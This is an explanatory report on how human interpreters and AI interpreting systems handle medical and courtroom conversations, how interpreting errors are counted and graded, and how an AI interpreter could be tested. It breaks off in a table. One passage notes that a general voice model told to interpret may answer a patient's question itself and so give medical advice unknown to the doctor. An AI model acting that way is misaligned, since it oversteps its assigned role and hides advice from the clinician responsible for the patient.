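# What professional interpreting teaches about AI systems that translate or mediate high-stakes conversations

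## How interpreters and AI interpreting systems work

Interpreting turns speech in one language into speech in another during a conversation. Translation, in the strict sense, deals with written text. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, points out that a translator can correct a leaflet before a patient sees it, but interpreting leaves no time for review. Hospitals, courts and public offices have long relied on human interpreters, and some now use or are considering software.

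Suppose a doctor who speaks only English asks a patient who speaks only Spanish whether she is allergic to any medicines. She answers, "Sí, a la penicilina. De niña me salieron ronchas, creo" ("Yes, to penicillin. I came out in hives as a girl, I think"). The doctor needs the interpretation to include the hives and the "I think" as well as the name of the drug, because hives point to an allergy more strongly than an upset stomach would, and "I think" is a reason to ask further.

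A human interpreter in the room waits for the doctor to finish, puts the question into Spanish, listens to the reply and then says in English, speaking as the patient, "Yes, to penicillin. I got hives when I was a girl, I think." The patient's own words are the source utterance, and the interpreter's English version is the rendition. If the interpreter says only "Yes, penicillin", the doctor doesn't hear about the hives or the patient's doubt and has no way of knowing that anything was left out. The patient's word "ronchas" can also mean the welts that insect bites leave, so an interpreter who is unsure may stop to ask the patient what she means and let the doctor know they are asking.

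### Modes of interpreting, and who does it

The interpreter in this example works consecutively, speaking only after each person stops. Consecutive interpreting suits questions and answers, but it lengthens the conversation and strains the interpreter's memory when a speaker talks for a long time. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, usually a few seconds behind. This saves time, but the interpreter has to start translating a sentence before hearing all of it. A German patient might say "Ich habe Penicillin als Kind nicht vertragen" ("I did not tolerate penicillin as a child"). The words for "not tolerated" come last, so an interpreter who starts too early has to guess them or correct herself aloud.

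Sight translation is a third task, in which the interpreter takes a document written in one language, such as an untranslated consent form, and reads it aloud in another. An AI system that accepts only audio cannot do this.

Interpreters can work remotely as well as on site. Haynes reports that US health systems buy interpreting by phone, by video and in person, and that a phone interpreter typically costs $2 to $5 a minute. Remote interpreting makes more languages available at short notice, but a phone interpreter cannot see a patient point to her arm or look puzzled, and the connection can fail. Staff at Contra Costa Health in California, which has 11 full-time interpreters, told Haynes that calls often dropped and that some emergency and maternity patients spoke languages that neither the staff nor the outside phone service could cover.

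A professional interpreter has training or certification in interpreting, though studies differ on how much they require. When no professional can be found, an ad hoc interpreter often steps in. This is an untrained bilingual person, such as a daughter, a nurse or a clerk. Some people fall between the two. Asian Health Services, a clinic network in Oakland, relies partly on community health workers and front-line staff who give language support as part of a broader job. A bilingual person may not be able to remember a long answer and repeat all of it, and a relative may also have views about what the doctor ought to hear.

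Any claim about how well AI interprets therefore depends on what it is compared with. An AI interpreter might do better than a hurried clerk but worse than a certified interpreter. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of recent research, treats professional interpreting as the benchmark for complex spoken care. It cites work in which professionals generally did better than informal interpreters and most digital tools.

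### The speech chain

The older design for an AI interpreter is a chain of separate programs that turn speech into text, translate the text, and turn the translation back into speech. A well-documented example is LingualAI, an application that researchers at UTHealth Houston built for clinics. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages, and the patient's answer about penicillin would pass through them as follows.

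1. **Voice capture.** A microphone picks up the patient's voice, together with whatever else is audible in the room.
2. **Speech recognition.** A program converts the sound into Spanish text. If it misses the quiet "creo" at the end, the patient's doubt is already lost.
3. **Refinement.** LingualAI uses the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary to improve that text. A garbled drug name might become "penicilina" again at this point. Clinicians can add unusual terms of their own.
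4. **Translation.** Another program turns the Spanish text into English text.
5. **Speech synthesis.** A synthetic voice reads the English text to the doctor.

Some products have no separate refinement stage. Haynes describes the basic sequence as recognition, translation and synthesis, with either a dedicated translation program or a large language model (a general text-producing AI) doing the translation.

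Each stage works mainly from the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can reach the doctor. Text also preserves little of the speaker's voice. A listener may learn as much from a long pause before "creo" ("I think") as from the word itself, but a plain transcript doesn't record the pause.

The chain also adds a delay, which Singh and colleagues calculated from the system's logs as an average of 9.7 seconds per message. People who share a language usually leave well under a second between turns, so it is generous to regard this delay, as the researchers do, as within the "typical conversational pause window". A consecutive interpreter slows a conversation too, but she can begin almost as soon as the speaker stops.

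### Speech to speech, and general models told to interpret

Newer models turn speech into translated speech without passing a finished transcript from one program to the next. OpenAI released one, gpt-realtime-translate, in May 2026. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* (2026), the company trained it on thousands of hours of professional interpreters' audio, partly so that it would wait for enough context before speaking. The model sends out translated audio a fifth of a second at a time while the speaker continues. Microsoft's *GPT Realtime Translate* contrasts this with chains of programs that cut speech into segments before translating it.

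Google's equivalent is Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. The company's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes the same trade-off that a simultaneous interpreter faces, between waiting for context and keeping up, and says that the model stays a few seconds behind the speaker. Both companies say that the translated voice follows the original speaker's tone. That could preserve some of what a chain loses, but it could also make a wrong rendition sound more like the patient.

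The third option is to instruct a general voice model, the kind that powers an assistant, to interpret. OpenAI advises against this for live interpreting. Such a model may answer a question or follow an instruction instead of translating it, and it usually needs the speakers to pause. In the allergy example, the patient might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen instead?" An interpreter would pass the question to the doctor, but a general model might answer it, and the doctor would not know that the patient had received medical advice.

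OpenAI's technical documentation, *Realtime translation*, distinguishes assistant sessions from translation sessions. In an assistant session, the model takes turns in a conversation and can call on other programs, while in a translation session it produces only translated audio and transcripts. This restriction keeps the model from joining the conversation, but it also leaves no obvious way for the model to signal that it missed a word. A developer who wants the system to ask for clarification of "ronchas" has to build that function around the model.

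LingualAI accepts custom medical terms, but according to OpenAI's developer guide, OpenAI's translation model does not accept a glossary, pronunciation guide or written instructions. OpenAI tells developers to test legal and medical terms directly.

### What each design leaves on record

A conversation through a human interpreter often leaves no record except the memories of the three people involved. A doctor can question the interpreter afterwards, and some interpreting companies monitor calls, but without a recording nobody can compare the interpreter's version with the original words.

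A system that chains speech recognition and translation can leave a detailed record. LingualAI shows the transcription and the translation on screen and keeps a conversation history. If a hospital also saves the audio and the text from each stage, a bilingual reviewer can find which stage introduced an error. For example, if the Spanish transcript contains "creo" but the English text has no "I think", the translation step dropped it. If "creo" is audible in the recording but missing from the transcript, the recognition step missed it. If the system saved only the refined text, the reviewer could not separate what the recogniser produced from what the refinement stage changed.

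With a speech-to-speech model, a transcript of the original speech may not show what the model translated from. OpenAI's model supplies a transcript of the translation, but a developer who also wants a transcript of the original speech must switch on a second model, gpt-realtime-whisper, which produces its own transcript from the audio. OpenAI's *Realtime out of band transcription*, which deals with the company's voice assistants, warns that a separate recogniser can produce text that differs from what the voice model worked from. Its example is a transcript reading "I had otoo accident", evidently a garbled "auto accident".

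A reviewer might see "penicilina" in the Spanish transcript and a different drug in the English one. The reviewer would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the translating model misheard or mistranslated the word. For assistants, OpenAI describes a remedy in which the voice model itself is asked for a transcript, which it produces using the whole session as context. But that transcript is a new output, not a record of how the model first processed the audio. In a dispute about what a patient or witness said, the original audio is still the evidence to rely on.

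### Systems in use in late 2026

The main systems are general speech models from large technology companies and products that smaller companies sell to hospitals. The table gives examples. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, including those Haynes collected from their websites and staff. Two further sources are OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which announced the translation model, and Lagonsin's *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (2026), which covers a trial in Melbourne.

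| System | Kind and languages | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-translate | Speech to speech; over 70 languages in, 13 out | Deutsche Telekom tests for multilingual voice support | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Speech to speech; over 70 languages | Google Translate app, Google Meet, tests of driver and passenger communication at Grab | Google |
| LanguageLine Automated Interpreter | AI interpreter with handover to a person | On sale from a large human interpreting company | Haynes |
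| No Barrier | Medical AI interpreter with handover to a person | More than 150 sites in 12 US states | Haynes |
| Opalite | Medical AI interpreter; over 150 languages | Hospitals, health centres and home care in at least 10 US states | Haynes |
| Heidi's translation tool | Medical AI interpreter; 10 languages at first | Trial in Monash Health's hospitals and clinics | Lagonsin |

The number of languages a system supports can be misleading, because a patient and a doctor need translation in both directions. OpenAI's model accepts about seventy input languages but produces only thirteen. An English-speaking doctor could use it to understand a patient speaking any of the seventy, but could use it to ask her questions only if her language is one of the thirteen.

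The distinction between human and AI interpreting services is also becoming less clear. In March 2026 Haynes listed Lexi, a Boston start-up, among the AI companies competing with established interpreting firms. By October one of those firms, Equiti, had bought it. In *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models*, Pennic (2026) reported that Equiti would offer immediate AI interpreting alongside its human interpreters, who cover more than 250 languages.

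Public bodies are interested in AI interpreting because of the number of interpreters they hire and the cost. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year and then asked technology companies for quotations, according to the Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, was also considering AI.

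AI interpreting looks much cheaper than human interpreting. Singh and colleagues put the running cost of a ten-minute conversation through LingualAI at three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a phone or video interpreter. OpenAI charges 3.4 cents a minute for its model, and a two-way conversation needs one session in each direction, so ten minutes costs about 68 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the output.

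But adoption is uneven. Monash Health is keeping professional interpreters, especially for complex or sensitive conversations. Asian Health Services uses AI for written drafts but not for interpreting. Opalite's customers already use its system in clinical discussions, although US rules do not accept AI as a stand-alone substitute for a qualified interpreter. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) describes some clinicians trying tools such as Google Translate when interpreters are scarce, late or expensive. It also notes that most of the research concerns written translation, so there is less evidence about live conversation.

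### Why the listener cannot check

The people who rely on a rendition usually cannot tell whether it is right, and this was true long before AI. For example, a doctor understands the English rendition but not the Spanish it came from, while the patient understands only the Spanish.

People can sometimes spot a mistranslation because the answer does not fit the question. Errors that produce a plausible answer are the dangerous ones. "Yes, to penicillin" and "No, not to penicillin" are both sensible replies to a question about allergies, so a doctor who hears the wrong one has no reason to doubt it. Briva-Iglesias warns that fluency is an unreliable guide to safety because a smooth sentence can hide a mistranslation, and he asks who is supposed to detect it.

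At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, an AI system drafts written discharge instructions in Spanish, and an interpreter corrects them before the family receives them. Haynes reports that this cut the work from about two hours per discharge to between five and ten minutes. A live conversation leaves no time for this kind of correction unless an interpreter listens in, and the hospital then still has to pay for an interpreter.

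On-screen transcripts help with only part of the problem. The doctor can check whether the system recognised her question correctly, and the patient can do the same for her answer if she reads Spanish comfortably. But neither can judge whether the translation is accurate.

Someone who knows both languages therefore has to compare source utterances with renditions before doctors and patients depend on a system, and decide how good an interpreter it must match. Once the system is in use, its designers must decide when it should interrupt a conversation. Doubt about the word "ronchas" may justify a question to the patient, but a system that queries every uncertain word will make the consultation unworkable. Both decisions depend on what counts as a faithful rendition, especially whether "Yes, she's allergic to penicillin" is good enough when the patient said "I think".

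## Counting and grading interpreter errors in clinics

Researchers measure interpreters' accuracy by recording real medical visits, comparing each utterance with its interpretation, and asking doctors how much harm each error could have done. They have used this method on human interpreters for more than twenty years. It requires only a recording of what each person said and what the other person heard, so evaluators can also use it on software. Some have begun to, as in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*.

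### From a recording to a score

For *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) audio-recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking adults to a public hospital clinic in Northern California and transcribed the recordings.

Bilingual coders then worked through the transcripts one unit at a time. A new unit began whenever a speaker paused after a statement or somebody else started talking, so a unit could range from a phrase to several paragraphs. The patient's answer about penicillin, including the hives and the "I think", might well be a single unit.

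Two behavioural scientists marked each unit as accurate or as containing one of six types of error. If a unit contained several errors, they recorded only the one that strayed furthest from the speaker's meaning. If an interpreter cut the patient's answer to "Yes, penicillin", they would record one omission, even though the interpreter had left out both the hives and the patient's doubt.

Two doctors then graded each error as clinically insignificant, or as mildly, moderately or highly significant. They asked whether it could affect a clinical decision or the patient's understanding of the diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. The scale they borrowed had a further level, "potentially life threatening", which they dropped because they found no error that serious. None of the coders knew which kind of interpreter had worked on a visit. They settled disagreements by discussion, replaying the audio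 when needed.

In *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care*, by Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues, interpreters who had not been at the visits translated the recordings into English before doctors graded them. This lets a doctor who speaks no Somali grade a Somali visit, but the second translation can contain its own errors.

The choice of unit can change the score considerably. *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation* (2004), by Barton Laws and colleagues, counts each stretch of continuous dialogue in one language as a unit. Jackson and colleagues count whatever a speaker says before the interpreter takes over. Suppose an interpreter has a one-in-ten chance of altering any given sentence. Reviewers will find alterations in 10% of units if each unit is one sentence, but in 41% if each is five sentences, although the interpreter is no worse.

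Longer turns are also harder to interpret. Parente, Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Team Practices and Interpreter Alterations on Family-Centered Rounds*, recorded ten ward rounds with Spanish-speaking families and found at least one alteration in 72% of 529 segments. The more sentences the medical team spoke before pausing, the more information and expressions of support the family missed. A likely cause is that interpreters have to remember more. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023), in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, cite two studies in which remote simultaneous interpreters made fewer errors than interpreters who waited for each speaker to finish, and suggest this was because they had less to remember.

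### Six types of error

The examples in this table all come from Nápoles and colleagues' recordings.

| Error | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something a speaker said | A doctor says that the patient has no infection and then asks about surgery on his face. The interpreter passes on only the part about surgery. |
| Addition | Puts in something nobody said | A patient says that he can't hear well and that his ears feel blocked on some days. The interpreter adds that he is deaf. |
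| Substitution | Replaces something with a different meaning | A patient says that she was given a medicine. The interpreter says that her medicine was changed. |
| Editorialising | Adds a personal opinion | A patient says that she has never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter remarks to the clinician that this makes no sense for someone with diabetes. |
| False fluency | Uses a wrong or invented word | A clinician gives a blood pressure of 100 over 60. In the interpreter's Spanish it becomes 100 over 610. |
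| Answering for a speaker | Answers a question instead of interpreting it | A clinician asks how often a patient has chest pain. The interpreter replies without putting the question to her. |

Nápoles and colleagues took the first five types from earlier research and added the sixth, answering for someone, after finding it in their transcripts. This error most distinguished untrained interpreters from trained ones, occurring in 16% of units with ad hoc interpreters and 1% with professionals. American Medical Network's *Interpreters in ER may limit medical errors* (2012) describes a family friend who told an emergency doctor that a child took no medicines and had no drug allergies, without asking the mother. A general voice model makes the same kind of error when it answers a patient's question about ibuprofen instead of interpreting it.

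Omissions were the most common type, at 65% of all errors. Substitutions made up only 12%, but the doctors graded 13% of them as moderately or highly significant, compared with 6% of omissions. Omissions still accounted for about 34 of the 62 errors with those grades because there were so many of them.

Researchers can classify the same error differently. When an interpreter answered a clinician's question about a patient's cold directly, Jackson and colleagues coded it as editorialising, while Nápoles and colleagues would have called it answering for the patient. Some types of error are easier to recognise than others. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters on the Accuracy*, two reviewers scored the errors of untrained interpreters who worked between Azeri and Persian for 20 emergency patients. The reviewers agreed completely on omissions and additions but only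 fairly well on mistranslations. This makes sense because a reviewer can see that a phrase is missing, but deciding whether "burning" is an acceptable rendition of "itching" takes judgement.

Reviewers must also decide whose errors to count. Kwan and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians made 76% of the false fluency errors in visits with a hospital interpreter. In more than half of these cases, the interpreter was out of the room or on the phone. In the rest, the interpreter did not correct the clinician.

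Nápoles and colleagues counted requests for clarification as accurate interpreting, such as when an interpreter stopped to check whether a patient should take cough syrup twice or four times a day. Professional interpreters asked for clarification in 10% to 12% of units.

### Three studies of real visits

A 2003 study led by the US paediatrician Glenn Flores covered 13 visits to a hospital's paediatric outpatient clinic. Professional hospital interpreters worked on six of the visits. The ad hoc interpreters included nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling. According to AHRQ, the US health research agency that helped fund the study, the team found 396 errors, or about 31 a visit, and judged that 63% of them had potential clinical consequences. This was true of 53% of hospital interpreters' errors and 77% of ad hoc interpreters' errors. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin,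 an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears. Another told a parent to spread hydrocortisone cream over an infant's whole body when the doctor had prescribed it for a rash on the face.

Flores repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the two biggest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) covers 57 visits recorded over 30 months, 20 with a professional interpreter, 27 with an ad hoc interpreter and 10 with none. The team counted 1,884 errors and judged 18% of them potentially consequential. The share was 12% for professionals, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% where there was no interpreter. In those last visits, the errors presumably came from doctors and families trying to speak each other's language. In Physician's Weekly, Flores gives the example of confusing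 tablespoons of medicine with teaspoons, which can triple the dose.

The 2012 study also compared professionals by hours of training. Those with at least 100 hours made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less, and 2% of their errors were consequential, compared with 12%. Years of experience made no significant difference. The consequential share for all professionals was also 12%, probably because the better-trained interpreters made too few errors to lower it much.

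Nápoles and colleagues studied adults rather than children and included interpreters who worked by video. They coded 2,944 units, of which 30% were inaccurate. The rate was 54% for ad hoc interpreters, 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video. The average visit contained 27 errors, and the doctors graded 7.1% of all errors as moderately or highly significant.

| Study | Visits | Errors per visit | Share judged consequential | Consequential errors per visit |
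|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores's 2003 study, from AHRQ | 13, paediatric clinic | 31 | 63% | 19 |
| Flores and colleagues | 57, paediatric emergency | 33 | 18% | 6 |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32, adult primary care | 27 | 7% | 2 |

Nápoles and colleagues found that professionals were still more accurate than ad hoc interpreters after adjusting for visit complexity and length and for the patients' age and sex. They label these results odds ratios, but the values are negative, which an odds ratio cannot be. The values make sense as logarithms of odds ratios. Converted, they mean that the odds of an inaccurate unit with a professional were about 0.29 times the odds with an ad hoc interpreter when the professional was in person, and 0.35 times when the professional was on video.

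The paper reports lower odds of moderately and highly significant errors with in-person professionals and describes the difference as significant. But the converted ratio is 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 2.5, which is consistent with either a large advantage or a large disadvantage for professionals. The study therefore shows that professionals made fewer errors, but not whether each error was less likely to be serious.

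### Why the consequential share fell from 53% to 12%

Between Flores's two studies, the share of professional interpreters' errors graded as consequential fell from 53% to 12%. The share also fell for ad hoc interpreters, who were untrained in both studies, from 77% to 22%. The number of errors per visit hardly changed. It is more likely that the graders used a stricter definition of "consequential", or that the visits were different, than that hospital interpreters had improved.

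The share of errors that a study reports as significant can depend heavily on its threshold. Nápoles and colleagues counted only moderate and high grades as significant, which gave 7.1%. But the average grade over all 871 errors was 1.67, on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (highly significant), so the doctors must have graded about half of the errors as mild. The mild share would be 53% if every error above mild was graded 3, and 46% if every one was graded 4. Adding the 7.1% gives between 53% and 60% that were at least mildly significant. With the same recordings and doctors' grades, a team that also counted mild errors would have reported a share close to the 63% in Flores's 2003 study.

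The type of visit matters too. Jackson and colleagues chose easy conditions at a medical centre in the Pacific Northwest. They recorded 38 routine visits by patients who already knew their doctor, with staff interpreters who had at least five years' service, and they excluded cancer, psychiatric illness and new symptoms. They report clinically significant alterations at a rate of 5%, about a fifth of which helped communication. An earlier study at the same centre covered intensive-care conferences, where agency interpreters worked with the families of gravely ill patients and doctors who had not met those patients before. Jackson and colleagues report that 78% of alterations in those conferences were potentially significant.

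The figure can also depend on how the question is worded. *How Effective Is Communication in the ICU*, a summary of the intensive-care study, reports that 93% of the alterations interfered with the goals of the conference. An interpreter who leaves out a doctor's expression of sympathy may cause no clinical harm but still defeat one of the purposes of the conference.

Jackson and colleagues' 5% differs from the other figures partly because it has a different denominator. Their abstract describes it as 5% of alterations, but their results table gives 5% of utterances. Since 31% of utterances contained an alteration, about 16% of alterations were significant. They call their 5% an order of magnitude smaller than the 53% in Flores's 2003 study, but the comparable figure is 16%, about a third of Flores's.

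The share of errors graded as clinically significant therefore means little outside the study that produced it. Researchers can use it to rank interpreters if the same people grade all of them on the same scale and in similar visits. Flores's two studies both ranked professionals above ad hoc interpreters, and that ranking is better evidence than any of the percentages. If a company reports that "only 5% of errors were clinically significant" for its AI interpreter, readers can conclude very little unless it also publishes the scale, the kinds of visit and the total number of errors.

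### Shares and counts

Even within one study, the share of errors that are consequential can mislead, because a patient's risk depends on how many consequential errors occur in the visit. Nápoles and colleagues' results show this if we multiply the errors per visit by the share that the doctors graded as moderately or highly significant.

| Interpreter | Visits | Errors per visit | Share consequential | Consequential errors per visit |
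|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 5 | 64 | 8% | 5.1 |
| Professional, on video | 22 | 19 | 7% | 1.3 |
| Professional, in person | 5 | 26 | 3% | 0.8 |

Ad hoc interpreters made about four times as many consequential errors as professionals on video. Comparing only the share of errors that were consequential hides this difference and makes the ad hoc interpreters look almost as safe. Part of the difference arose because the ad hoc visits contained more talk, but a large gap remains after accounting for that. Ad hoc interpreters made 4.4 consequential errors per 100 units of speech, compared with 1.6 for professionals on video and 0.7 for professionals in person.

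The share of errors that are consequential can rise when an interpreter improves. Suppose an AI interpreter makes 30 errors a visit, 3 of them consequential, and its developer removes 20 of the harmless ones. That share rises from 10% to 30%, but patients are no worse off.

The effect of training also looks larger in consequential errors per visit than in either total errors or the share that were consequential. If the medians in the 2012 study are typical, interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made about 0.24 consequential errors a visit (2% of 12), or about one every four visits. Those with less training made about four a visit (12% of 33), roughly sixteen times as many. This is a rough estimate because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

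### Weaknesses in the evidence

None of these studies randomly assigned interpreters to patients. A patient who brings an adult son may be sicker or more confused than one who comes alone, which may make the conversation harder to interpret. Nápoles and colleagues considered random assignment, but clinic staff thought it unethical to give patients an untrained interpreter when professionals were available. The finding on training hours has the same weakness, since people who complete 100 hours of training may differ from those who don't. It also rests on only 20 visits with professionals. The finding still deserves to be taken seriously, particularly because the professionals in the Nápoles and Jackson studies qualified with courses of just 40 hours.

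Nápoles and colleagues' results for ad hoc interpreters come from only five visits, interpreted by four adult children and a nurse. The team did not record which professional interpreted each visit, so one or two weak interpreters could have shaped the results.

Most of the evidence concerns Spanish. Jackson and colleagues found alterations in 22% of utterances in Spanish visits, 28% in Cantonese, 34% in Somali, 35% in Vietnamese and 56% in Mandarin. But a single interpreter handled all three Mandarin visits, and no more than five worked in any other language, so the differences may reflect the individual interpreters as much as the languages. An evaluator cannot assume from these figures that a result in Spanish carries over to Vietnamese.

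The most important limitation is that the doctors graded potential harm. They read what the interpreter said and judged what might follow, but did not find out whether the patient was harmed. For example, Nápoles and colleagues graded one error about extra-strength Tylenol, a painkiller, as highly significant. The doctor said to take two tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four, which could raise the daily dose from 4 grams to 6. But the patient might have checked the packet and never taken the extra tablets.

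Errors can also spread further than the graders assumed. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had three Spanish-speaking medical students act out five scripted visits containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. They played the recordings to two AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a visit and write the clinical note. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Most errors in interpreting the patient's words got through, 8 out of 10 with one scribe and all 10 with the other. In one script the interpreter left out a patient's remark that he did not hear well, and one of the notes stated that he had no other hearing problems, so the next doctor to read it would have no reason to ask about his hearing.

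Surveying clinicians and patients does not solve these problems. In a survey by Nápoles and colleagues, clinicians rated ad hoc interpreters at 3.5 on a five-point scale and in-person professionals at 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors who read the transcripts rated the same ad hoc interpreting at 1.8. Patients preferred video interpreters to professionals in the room, although the two groups were about equally accurate and came from the same staff. A satisfaction survey can show whether people will accept an AI interpreter, but not whether it is accurate.

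### A test design to copy

An evaluator can adapt the clinical method to an AI interpreter as follows.

1. **Choose the visits.** Include difficult conversations as well as routine ones, in every language the hospital plans to use. Score both directions separately, because a system may interpret the doctor well and the patient badly. Scripted visits with actors are safer for a first test and let every interpreter face the same material, but real patients are less orderly.

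2. **Record and transcribe.** Save the original speech and the interpreter's output as audio, and have bilingual people transcribe both. Do not use the AI system's own transcript as the reference, because any word that its speech recogniser missed will vanish from the test. An AI scribe's note is unsuitable for the same reason.

3. **Fix the units.** Treat each turn handed to the interpreter as one unit, and note how many sentences it contains. Results for short and long turns can then be reported separately.

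4. **Code the errors.** Give two bilingual coders the transcripts without saying who or what did the interpreting. Ask them to record every error in a unit, not only the worst, and to mark helpful changes and requests for clarification separately. Mix in some transcripts with planted errors, like those that Rabotin and colleagues scripted, to find out how many the coders miss.

5. **Grade the harm.** Have two clinicians grade each error independently on the four-level scale before they discuss it. Give them a written example for each level. The Tylenol error could stand for "highly significant". For "moderately significant", Nápoles and colleagues offer a patient who said that his chest did not hurt but that he was short of breath, and whose interpreter reported chest pain.

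6. **Report counts.** Publish the number of errors at each of the four levels, per visit and per 100 units, broken down by error type, language and direction. Readers who think that mild errors matter can then set their own bar.

7. **Record enough visits.** Interpreters who make 0.24 consequential errors a visit would make about five in 20 visits, and chance alone could easily turn that into two or eight. A trial of 20 visits could expose a very poor system, but it could not show that a good one matches a well-trained interpreter.

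## What courtroom studies find when the wording changes

An interpreter can keep every fact that a witness gives and still change a case. Jurors and judges decide whether to believe a witness partly from the way she speaks, and lawyers use the form of their questions to control what she can say. Suppose a lawyer says, "You took the money, didn't you?" and the interpreter asks the witness in her own language, "Did you take the money?" A reviewer who checked only the facts would mark this as accurate, even though the interpreter turned an accusation into a request for information.

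An utterance's pragmatic force is what it does beyond its literal content, such as accusing, softening or pressing for an answer. In *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Hale separates an utterance's general point from its force and from its likely effect on the listener. In one of her examples, a father responds to an offer by telling his daughter in Italian to call the other man an idiot. The daughter says in English, "My father won't accept your offer." She keeps the point, his refusal, but the other man doesn't know he has been insulted and so has no reason to react. Hale argues that a rendition isn't accurate if it keeps only the point.

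### How interpreters change lawyers' questions

Most of the evidence comes from recordings of real hearings. For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson taped 114 hours of Spanish and English proceedings over seven months in federal, state and municipal courts in the United States. She found that interpreters could make a lawyer sound more polite or a witness less cooperative, mostly without noticing. Hale (1997), in *The interpreter on trial*, found that court interpreters had more difficulty matching the pragmatic force of an utterance (its intended effect) than translating legal terminology, although the professional interpreters Berk-Seligson asked overwhelmingly named vocabulary as their main linguistic problem. Testing an AI system only on terms such as "arraignment" therefore leaves out the harder part of the job.

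In one of Berk-Seligson's recordings, a defence lawyer asked what a man's destination was, and the interpreter told the lawyer that she had already translated that. "Try again," he replied. Lawyers often repeat a question in cross-examination to stress a point or draw out a contradictory answer. The interpreter was trying to save time, but the lawyer was repeating the question deliberately.

Questions also differ in how much they restrict the answer. "What happened next?" lets the witness tell the story, while "You saw a red car, didn't you?" gives her one version of events to accept or reject. Researchers consider statements like the second, with or without a tag such as "didn't you?", the most coercive type of question.

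Three studies that Hale reviews suggest that interpreters often change this pressure:

- Berk-Seligson examined how one interpreter handled 504 leading questions. About half of the renditions were inaccurate, either because the interpreter dropped the tag or other leading part, or because the new version was more or less leading than the original.
- Rigney studied 964 questions that lawyers put to one witness through one interpreter in the O. J. Simpson trial. Of the Spanish renditions, 40.4% departed from the original in content or in force.
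- Hale studied 1,957 questions and 13 interpreters in New South Wales, Australia. The interpreters left out the tag 52.12% of the time.

Leaving out the tag is sometimes the best choice, so Hale's 52% is not an error rate. An English-speaking lawyer who says "So you just found the money, did you?" with a falling tone is expressing sarcastic disbelief. Hale argues that any Spanish tag would turn this into a genuine question. Several interpreters in her sample began with "Así que" ("So") instead, which kept the suspicion without a tag. A program that compared transcripts and counted missing tags would mark these good renditions as mistakes.

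Interpreters dropped the small words at the start of questions even more consistently. In the 17 New South Wales local court cases Hale studied, they almost always left out "well", "now" and "you see", probably because the words seemed unimportant and are hard to translate. Lawyers questioning their own witnesses used "well" and "now" mainly to keep control and to link one question to the next. In cross-examination, all three words made a question more confrontational.

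An interpreter can also drop an assumption built into a question. In CREST's *Interpreting and translation in the police setting*, Greta Esposito, a doctoral researcher at Lancaster University, gives an example from a police interview. An officer asked in Italian, "So, what did she say about Amanda?" The interpreter asked in English, "Did she say anything about Amanda?" The officer's wording implied that the woman had talked about Amanda, but the interpreter's version gave the interviewee an easy way to say no.

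The form of a question can reverse the meaning of the answer. In a case in Australia's Northern Territory, a lawyer asked an Aboriginal witness, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness said "Yes", and the interpreter had to explain that the witness was agreeing that the man did not go. An interpreter who knows that a language works this way can turn the negative question into a positive one, which departs from the lawyer's words but lets the court understand the answer.

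### How interpreters change witnesses' answers

In the 1970s and 1980s, the American researcher William O'Barr and his colleagues studied how people speak in court. They called speech "powerless" if it was excessively polite and full of hesitations, fillers, false starts and hedges such as "I think" and "sort of". Volunteers acting as jurors rated witnesses who spoke this way as less credible, competent and intelligent than witnesses who gave the same facts without those features.

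Interpreters can move a witness from one style to the other. Berk-Seligson studied testimony that 27 witnesses gave through six interpreters and found that the interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations and polite forms of address. One defendant said "Es una casa chica" ("It's a small house"), and the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house." The added "Well" doesn't change the fact, but it makes the defendant seem to have paused before a simple answer.

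Hale found a more mixed pattern in 1,379 answers from 17 Australian cases. The English renditions contained more hesitations and grammatical errors than the Spanish originals, but fewer repetitions, fillers and hedges. Some interpreters usually made witnesses sound less confident, some usually made them sound more polished, and others did both with no clear pattern. A witness's credibility may therefore depend on which interpreter is assigned, and an average across interpreters would hide these differences.

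Interpreters also changed register, or level of formality. Hale found that they tended to make witnesses sound more formal in English and the court sound less formal in Spanish. A study of British Sign Language interpreters in Scottish courts found that they replaced "incident" with "trouble" and "assume" with "think". The interpreters believed that deaf witnesses would not understand the original words, although British Sign Language has equivalents for both.

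The table sets some originals beside their renditions. The examples marked "invented" illustrate patterns that Hale describes.

| Feature | Original | Rendition | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
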